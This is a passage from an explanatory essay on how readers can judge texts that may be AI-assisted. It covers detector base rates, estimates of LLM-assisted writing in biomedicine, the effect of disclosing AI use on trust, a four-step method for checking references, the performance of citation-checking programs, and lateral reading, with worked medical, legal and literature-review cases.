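P(machine-written, given a flag) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.91.

About one in eleven flagged texts was therefore written by a human, although the detector wrongly flags only one human text in a hundred. The table compares this with a setting in which models wrote 80% of the texts.

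| Per 1,000 texts | 10% machine-written | 80% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 95 | 760 |
| Human texts flagged | 9 | 2 |
| Chance that a flagged text is machine-written | 91% | 99.7% |
| Machine texts missed | 5 | 40 |
| Human texts not flagged | 891 | 198 |
| Chance that an unflagged text is machine-written | 0.6% | 17% |

As machine text becomes more common, a detector's flag is more likely to be right and a clean result is more likely to be wrong. If the detector missed 25% of machine text, as Pangram did with scientific imitations, an unflagged text in the second setting would have about an even chance of being machine-written.

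### How common AI-assisted writing has become

In biomedicine, the share of papers with some AI-assisted writing may be higher than 80%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analyzed 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They measured how often papers used words that models favor, such as "delves" and "potential," and did not try to classify individual papers.

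Let q be the share of papers that now contain a certain word, and p the share that would contain it if nobody used language models, which the researchers estimated from the trend between 2018 and 2022. If β is the share of papers with AI-assisted writing, and r is the share of those papers that contain the word, then

q = (1 − β)p + βr.

Nobody knows r, but it can't be more than 1, so

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

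In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these," compared with an expected 33%. At least 25% of abstracts (0.17/0.67) must have had help from a model. Counting a single word misses many papers, so the researchers counted papers that contained any word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest reliable lower bound. For full papers that month, this lower bound was 89%.

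This figure includes light editing of a single section. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The overall figure also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed the earlier trend, although some people may have picked up words from chatbots and others may now avoid those words. But it agrees fairly well with a mid-2025 Wiley survey in which over 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing.

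Richard She, in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, used Pangram on papers in 13 major journals and found an AI-written passage in only 12.4% of those from 2025. Pangram looks for passages that read as if a model wrote them, whereas word counts also pick up traces of editing, so the two figures measure different things. Major journals also may not be typical.

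If 89% of papers are AI-assisted, knowing that a paper is one of them doesn't help a reader much in judging whether it is sound. Suppose that 5% of papers are unsound and, to take the case least favorable to AI, that all of those were AI-assisted. Then 5 of every 89 assisted papers would be unsound, so learning that a paper was AI-assisted should raise a reader's estimate that it is unsound from 5% to only 5.6%. He could avoid every unsound paper by reading only unassisted ones, but that would leave him with 11% of the literature.

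AI assistance is probably only loosely connected to poor scholarship. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are more common in papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. Most assisted papers, however, have none. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), based on 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of poorer scholarship.

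Good prose has also become a weaker sign of a good paper. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the researcher De Vaan says that reviewers now receive weaker papers "that look really good on the outside." Clumsy writing used to give reviewers some warning, though relying on it was unfair to scientists writing in a second language. Holzwarth's team found that AI use was much more common in countries where English isn't the main language, so readers who distrust AI-assisted prose may mostly be distrusting those scientists.

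### What disclosure does to trust

Authors could say that they used AI, but readers tend to trust them less when they do. Akpinar and colleagues summarize the research, including 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. In those experiments, disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust in people and organizations, mainly because it made their work seem less legitimate. The drop was smaller among people with a favorable view of AI.

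Several of these experiments show that the drop does not depend on quality. In one, people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labeled as human-written. In another, students preferred ChatGPT's correct answers to experts' answers when they did not know the source, but favored the experts once they did. A useful warning would lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones, but these labels made people doubt text that was just as good or better.

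Beliefs about authorship have a similar effect even when mistaken. In Akpinar's own experiment, people's ratings of an abstract shifted with how much they thought a model had contributed, which they could not reliably judge. They rated abstracts highest when a person had written them and a model had edited them, and lowest when a model had written them alone. This is some evidence that AI help can improve a text, though the model was small and people rated how the abstracts read without checking them against the papers.

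Authors who disclose AI use therefore risk losing trust, while those who don't will probably not be found out. The experiments on trust do not show how many authors stay silent for this reason. But newspapers rarely disclose AI use, and Holzwarth and colleagues note that academic authors often don't either, so readers can infer very little from a missing disclosure. If the authors who disclose are mostly the conscientious ones, readers who trust disclosed text less will penalize the people most likely to have checked it.

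### Why authorship can still matter

Knowing that a model wrote a text can still tell a reader which mistakes to look for. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, whose work Akpinar and colleagues cite, found that models summarizing scientific papers tend to exaggerate and overgeneralize the findings, so readers should compare a summary's broadest claims with the original. If a model without web search wrote a reference list, readers should check the co-authors closely, because models often invent them, while a person working from memory would be more likely to leave them out.

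Authorship also determines who can answer questions about the text. Karr and colleagues advise universities to treat a detector's score as weak evidence, look at drafts and revision histories, and ask the author to explain the work. In early 2025 the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student partly because reviewers thought his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. He said he had used AI only to check grammar. Similar wording could not settle the matter, but his drafts or his answers to questions about the subject might have.

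A model can also answer questions, but its assurances may be unreliable, as Schwartz found with *Varghese*. A person who wrote a text can usually say where a claim came from and why she believed it. Someone who signed a model's draft without checking it may be unable to, and that failure gives the reader a better reason to doubt the claim than any detector's score.

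## How a reader can decide how far to trust a text

Readers can compare a text with outside sources, which works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. This is useful because many texts have no known author, and readers can seldom question an author who is known.

### Which claims to check first

Hardly anyone has time to check a whole text, so a reader should start with the claims his decision depends on. Looking a claim up is worthwhile if

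P(the claim is wrong) × P(the check would reveal this) × cost of acting on the mistake > cost of the check.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man the deadline for a tax appeal. Missing it would cost him $2,000, and he thinks there is a 3% chance that the date is wrong. The tax authority's website would almost certainly show him the right date, so five minutes of checking saves him about $60 on average. The chatbot's summary of the history of tax appeals may contain more mistakes, but they would cost him nothing.

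Among the claims that matter, a reader should check most carefully the specific details that people rarely write about, such as the dose of a drug for an uncommon condition. Models have to guess at these more often than at famous facts. On familiar subjects, a model may instead give the standard answer to a question that is slightly different from the standard one, so a reader in unusual circumstances should make sure the answer takes those circumstances into account.

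Quotations are also worth checking early because a text search of the source usually shows within a minute or two whether the exact words appear there. The lawyer who attributed invented quotations to real court decisions could have caught every one of them this way.

### Four checks on a reference

A reader can check a reference in four steps, from the quickest to the slowest:

1. *Does the identifier resolve?* A DOI or similar identifier should lead to a record of the work. If it leads nowhere, the reference may be fabricated, or it may be a corrupted reference to a real work.
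2. *Does it lead to the named title?* This catches references that borrow a real identifier from another work. If the titles differ, or there is no identifier, the reader should search for the title in several indexes. A title that appears in none of them suggests a fabricated reference.
3. *Do all the authors match?* This catches corrupted references with invented co-authors, which models often produce after a correct first name on the list. It also catches fabrications that closely imitate a real title.
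4. *Does the work say what the text cites it for?* Only this step catches unsupported citations.

The first step is weak by itself. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on real and false references to computer science papers. A program that only looked up DOIs caught 22% of the false ones. A false reference may have no DOI, or one that belongs to a real paper.

Failing an early step doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated either. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) checked 9,281 references in 50 survey papers about language models. Thirty of them cited a real work but gave the identifier of a different one. Two others had numbers that a computing publisher displays as DOIs but has never registered, so they could not resolve even though the citing authors had copied them correctly.

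### A published fabrication

İlter found 13 references that appeared to be fabricated. One cites Self-Refine, a real method for getting a language model to improve its own answers, which Madaan and colleagues presented at a conference in 2023.

This reference passes the first step because its identifier is correct for the Self-Refine paper. At the second step, the reader finds a paper on Self-Refine, but the reference adds "with GPT-4" to the title. He might attribute this to a change of title, since authors sometimes rename preprints. The third step shows that the reference is wrong, because the listed authors are invented and Madaan is not among them. He may still want to take the fourth step, because the paper is real and might support the claim.

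İlter counts this as a fabrication because no publication has both that title and those authors. It could also count as a corrupted reference to the real paper. Kim and colleagues point out that conferences have not agreed on how to separate fabricated references from corrupted ones, and that changing the definition changes which checker performs best. The distinction matters less to a reader, because in either case it seems that nobody compared the reference with the paper.

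Another of the 13 shows why readers should compare authors' first names as well as their surnames. It credits Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen with an article on "value-based biases" in the journal *Patterns*. The closest real article is by Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others, and it appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a different title. All three surnames match, so someone who compared only surnames might think the authors had changed their title.

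### Whether the work supports the claim

The fourth step takes the longest because the reader has to find the relevant passage and understand it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that used three focus groups and cited a paper as recommending that number. The cited paper only counted the focus groups in 220 published studies, where the number ranged from 1 to 96, and made no recommendation. Its authors later checked 205 articles that cited it and found that about half wrongly presented its description as advice.

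A reader who only glanced at the abstract would have seen that the paper was about numbers of focus groups and accepted the citation. To check a citation, a reader needs to ask what the cited work did, whom or what it studied, and how firm its conclusion was. Many claims that the cited source doesn't support are close to the truth but broader or more definite than the source.

A citation also does not show that a model took the sentence from the cited work. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes van Dort and Heuss's study of a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model cited a passage was separable from whether its statement came from that passage.

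Human authors often make these mistakes, so a single one is weak evidence of how a text was written. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of medical writing and found no improvement in accuracy since the 1980s. At their estimated error rate of 16.9%, a reader who checks five random citations has about a 60% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.831⁵), even if no model was involved.

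The errors also differ in importance. One paper referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another made a firm claim about memory in people with Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Baethge and Jergas count only the second kind as serious. They also found that about 5.3% of citations led to a work that was quoting another source, so the reader would have to repeat the fourth step on that other source.

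### What a sample can show

Checking a random sample is a cheap way to find out whether a text has many fabricated references. If k of its N references are fabricated and the reader checks n of them, the chance that he finds at least one is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that 2 of 40 references are fabricated and he checks 5. He finds neither if both are among the 35 he leaves unchecked, which has a probability of (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or about 76%. He therefore has a 24% chance of finding at least one.

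The table compares this example with two published papers. One, a survey paper that İlter examined, had 7 fabricated references out of 336. The other, from the Lancet audit, had 18 among the 30 references checked. The Decoder reports that it was a urology paper and that all 18 closely matched its narrow surgical subject.

| Fabricated references | Check 3 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
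| 2 of 40 | 15% | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 7 of 336 | 6% | 10% | 19% | 35% |
| 18 of 30 | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% | 100% |

Checking three references would almost certainly have exposed the urology paper, although its references looked right for the subject. But most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, and a small sample will usually miss those. A reader who must avoid relying on a fabricated source should therefore check every reference behind the claims they need and sample only from the rest.

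Finding one fabricated reference can tell him a lot about the others. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody checked the text before publication. Suppose also that a sample of five would turn up a fabrication in 24% of unchecked texts and 1% of checked ones. (The 20% and 1% are invented.) If he finds one, then

P(unchecked, given a find) = (0.24 × 0.20) / (0.24 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

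This is the probability that nobody checked the text, not the probability that any particular claim in it is false. But the reader now has good reason to check every claim he intends to use. İlter's results support this, because 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers and 46 of the 50 papers had none.

If all five references turn out to be real, the probability that nobody checked the text falls only from 20% to 16%:

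P(unchecked, given no find) = (0.76 × 0.20) / (0.76 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 0.16.

A small clean sample proves little because most unchecked texts would pass too. A larger sample is more informative because an unchecked text would pass 20 checks only 24% of the time. If a checked text would pass 96% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that the text is unchecked to about 6%. The result still doesn't show whether the cited sources support the claims unless the reader took the fourth step for each reference.

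The reader also has to be sure that a reference he calls fabricated really is. If he mistakes a real but hard-to-find work for a fabrication in 5% of samples, then finding an apparent fabrication raises the probability that nobody checked the text properly to only about 54%. This is because many of the apparent fabrications would come from texts that someone had checked properly.

### Programs that check references

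Several programs carry out the first three steps automatically. CiteAudit extracts the details of each reference from a document and looks for the work among those it has already verified, then on the web. If that fails, it searches scholarly databases. At each stage a language model compares what the program found with the reference. Shi, Sun and colleagues (*CiteAudit*, 2026) tested the program on 3,356 references from real manuscripts and compared it with GPTZero's reference checker.

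In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran an independent but much smaller test of five other checkers on three documents. The table includes three of those checkers and AtomGPT's Hallucination Detector. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AtomGPT's tool on 100 false references from papers accepted by a leading AI conference.

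| Checker | False or faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
| GPTZero | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |
| AtomGPT | 94 of 100 (94%) | not measured |

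CiteAudit has by far the best combination of results, but its own developers tested it. The AtomGPT test contained no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have got a perfect score. Its figure of 94 combines 66 references that the program firmly rejected with 28 that it labelled only "partial" matches.

The AtomGPT checker scores each reference against the closest record in Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers:

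score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.25 × author similarity + 0.15 × journal similarity.

Each similarity runs from 0 to 100, and a reference passes with a score of 80 or more. If the program can't read the authors or the journal, it uses the title's similarity instead. One false reference had an exactly matching title, a third of its authors right and no readable journal. It scored 60 for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the journal, so it passed with 83.3.

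Neralla and colleagues found that these weights should be reversed, so that author similarity counts for more than title similarity. The false references averaged 62 for title similarity but only 8 for author similarity, so comparing the author names exposed most of them. A person checking references by hand should also check the authors, even when the title is familiar.

### False alarms and missing records

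Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when false references are rare. Kim and colleagues tested language models and other checkers, which wrongly flagged 4% to 70% of real references. They calculated that if 2% of references were false, about one in six flags from the best independent checker would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the worst. They point out that flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author, and recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that NeurIPS 2026, like ICLR before it, took this approach and passed references flagged by a program to human reviewers.

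Many real references are wrongly flagged as false because an index does not cover them. Theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often missing, and even ordinary papers are routinely missing from one index or another. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search several databases, it caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. They advise flagging a work only if it is missing from all the databases, and leaving the other cases to a person. Recent papers are also wrongly flagged more often. Without a search, GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

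A program can also misread the text it is checking. In January 2026, İlter first audited the same 50 survey papers using references taken from PDF files, and reported that 17% of the references led nowhere. Many DOIs had failed because the program had joined them to the words that followed. That November, İlter repeated the audit using the authors' original files and withdrew the result. None of the 939 entries flagged by the first audit was a fabrication. Of these, 652 led to the cited work and 208 matched no reference, apparently because they were scraps of tables and captions.

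İlter therefore recommends separating "not found" from "not checked." A reference is "not found" only if every search ran properly and none returned a match. If a database was down or the program garbled the title, the reference is "not checked," because the failed search gives no evidence about whether the work exists.

Language models can help with the fourth step, but their results need checking. Liu and colleagues gave eight models citations paired with source passages and asked whether each citation was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. When they reasoned step by step, the models were right about whether a citation was correct in roughly 96% of cases. They were much worse at identifying the type of error, especially when a claim was broader than the source or only partly supported by it. The researchers had written most of the errors themselves, and they supplied the right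 passage each time, whereas a reader with a 30-page article has to find it first. A model can suggest where to look, but the reader should still read the passage.

### Agreement between models

A reader with no database at hand could ask several models for references and keep those that more than one gives. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that, for ten models without web search, only 16.5% of the titles given by a single model matched a real record, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Asking one model the same question three times also helped. Of the references that came up more than once, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that came up only once.

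This makes sense if invented references are guesses, because two models are unlikely to invent the same title. But by Goldman's reasoning, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence if it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Two models from the same developer probably share much of their training, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had far more titles in common than most pairs. Models are also more likely to agree on famous works. A rarely cited paper that only one model names may be real and exactly what the reader needs, so he should look it up before discarding it.

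### Evidence outside the text

A reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a computer-checked proof, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026. The proof contains all its own evidence, so the reader only has to trust the checking programs and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

Most expert claims depend on evidence outside the text. Suppose a report says that a drug lowered blood pressure in 400 patients. A program could repeat the calculations but not establish whether the patients existed, took the drug or had their blood pressure measured properly. Readers have to rely on the people who ran the trial, and so need to know something about them.

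Professional fact-checkers evaluate an unfamiliar website by lateral reading, which *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes as leaving the site to search the web before spending time on it. They open new tabs to see what others say about the site and its claims, and they look through the search results before clicking on one. When Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared fact-checkers with academics and college students, the academics and students often reached the wrong conclusion because they judged sites by features such as appearance.

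Schools can teach the habit. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) trained high school teachers in an urban district, who then taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. Their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students also learned to evaluate sources better in an online course with no live classes. These results are encouraging, but both studies tested students on websites before chatbots were common, and neither shows whether students kept up the habit outside the tests.

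A chatbot's answer has no "About" page, so readers should look into the sources it cites and search for the claim separately. If a journal is unfamiliar, they can find out who publishes it and whether researchers elsewhere cite it. The gravitational-wave physicists used some of these signs to dismiss a fringe paper without studying it. If five other sites make the same claim, readers should check where those sites got it, because they may all have copied one source or asked the same chatbot.

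### A medical question

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two of her medicines are safe to take together. A supporter of the imitation view would tell her to ignore how knowledgeable the answer sounds. He would also warn that the chatbot may have given the usual advice and overlooked something unusual about her, such as kidney disease.

A patient who holds the guessing view would ask how often the chatbot is right about drug interactions, and would trust it less on a rarely prescribed drug. They would prefer a system that looks up the interaction and declines to answer when it finds nothing. On the accountability view, the patient should ask a pharmacist, who can see their other prescriptions and is responsible for the advice.

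The pharmacist is the best choice here because a mistake could do serious harm and asking takes little effort. The chatbot can still help her prepare her questions. If she only wanted to know why a medicine tastes bitter, an answer that is usually right would be good enough.

### A legal brief

A judge or opposing lawyer who receives a brief should look up every case it cites, because one invented case can decide an argument. If 1 of 20 cited cases is invented, checking 5 at random finds it only a quarter of the time.

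On the guessing view, it makes sense to check obscure decisions and page references first. On the imitation view, it makes sense to read the important decisions closely, since a model may name a real case but state the opposite of what the court decided. On the accountability view, the lawyer who signs should have done both already. His signature gives the court someone to sanction, but it does not prove that he has read the cases, as LoDuca showed in *Mata*. On all three views, the lawyer should read each decision before citing it.

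### A literature review

A literature review may cite hundreds of works, and few readers can check them all. A researcher who wants to use two of its conclusions should apply all four steps to the references that support them. She can then check ten of the other references, chosen at random. If she finds a fabricated reference, she should stop relying on the review as a summary and use it only as a list of works to look up.

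Supporters of the guessing view would have a reader look first at recent and rarely cited papers, where models invent more. Supporters of the imitation view would worry more about sentences that sum up many studies, because a model can write a convincing generalization that none of the studies supports. Supporters of the accountability view would have her write to the authors and ask how they found and selected the studies. Authors who did the work should be able to send her their search terms and their reasons for leaving studies out.

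Their answer would also help when a review omits studies that disagree with it. Checking the references can't reveal the omission, because every one may be real and correctly described. To find the missing studies, the reader has to search for them herself or compare the review with another on the same question.
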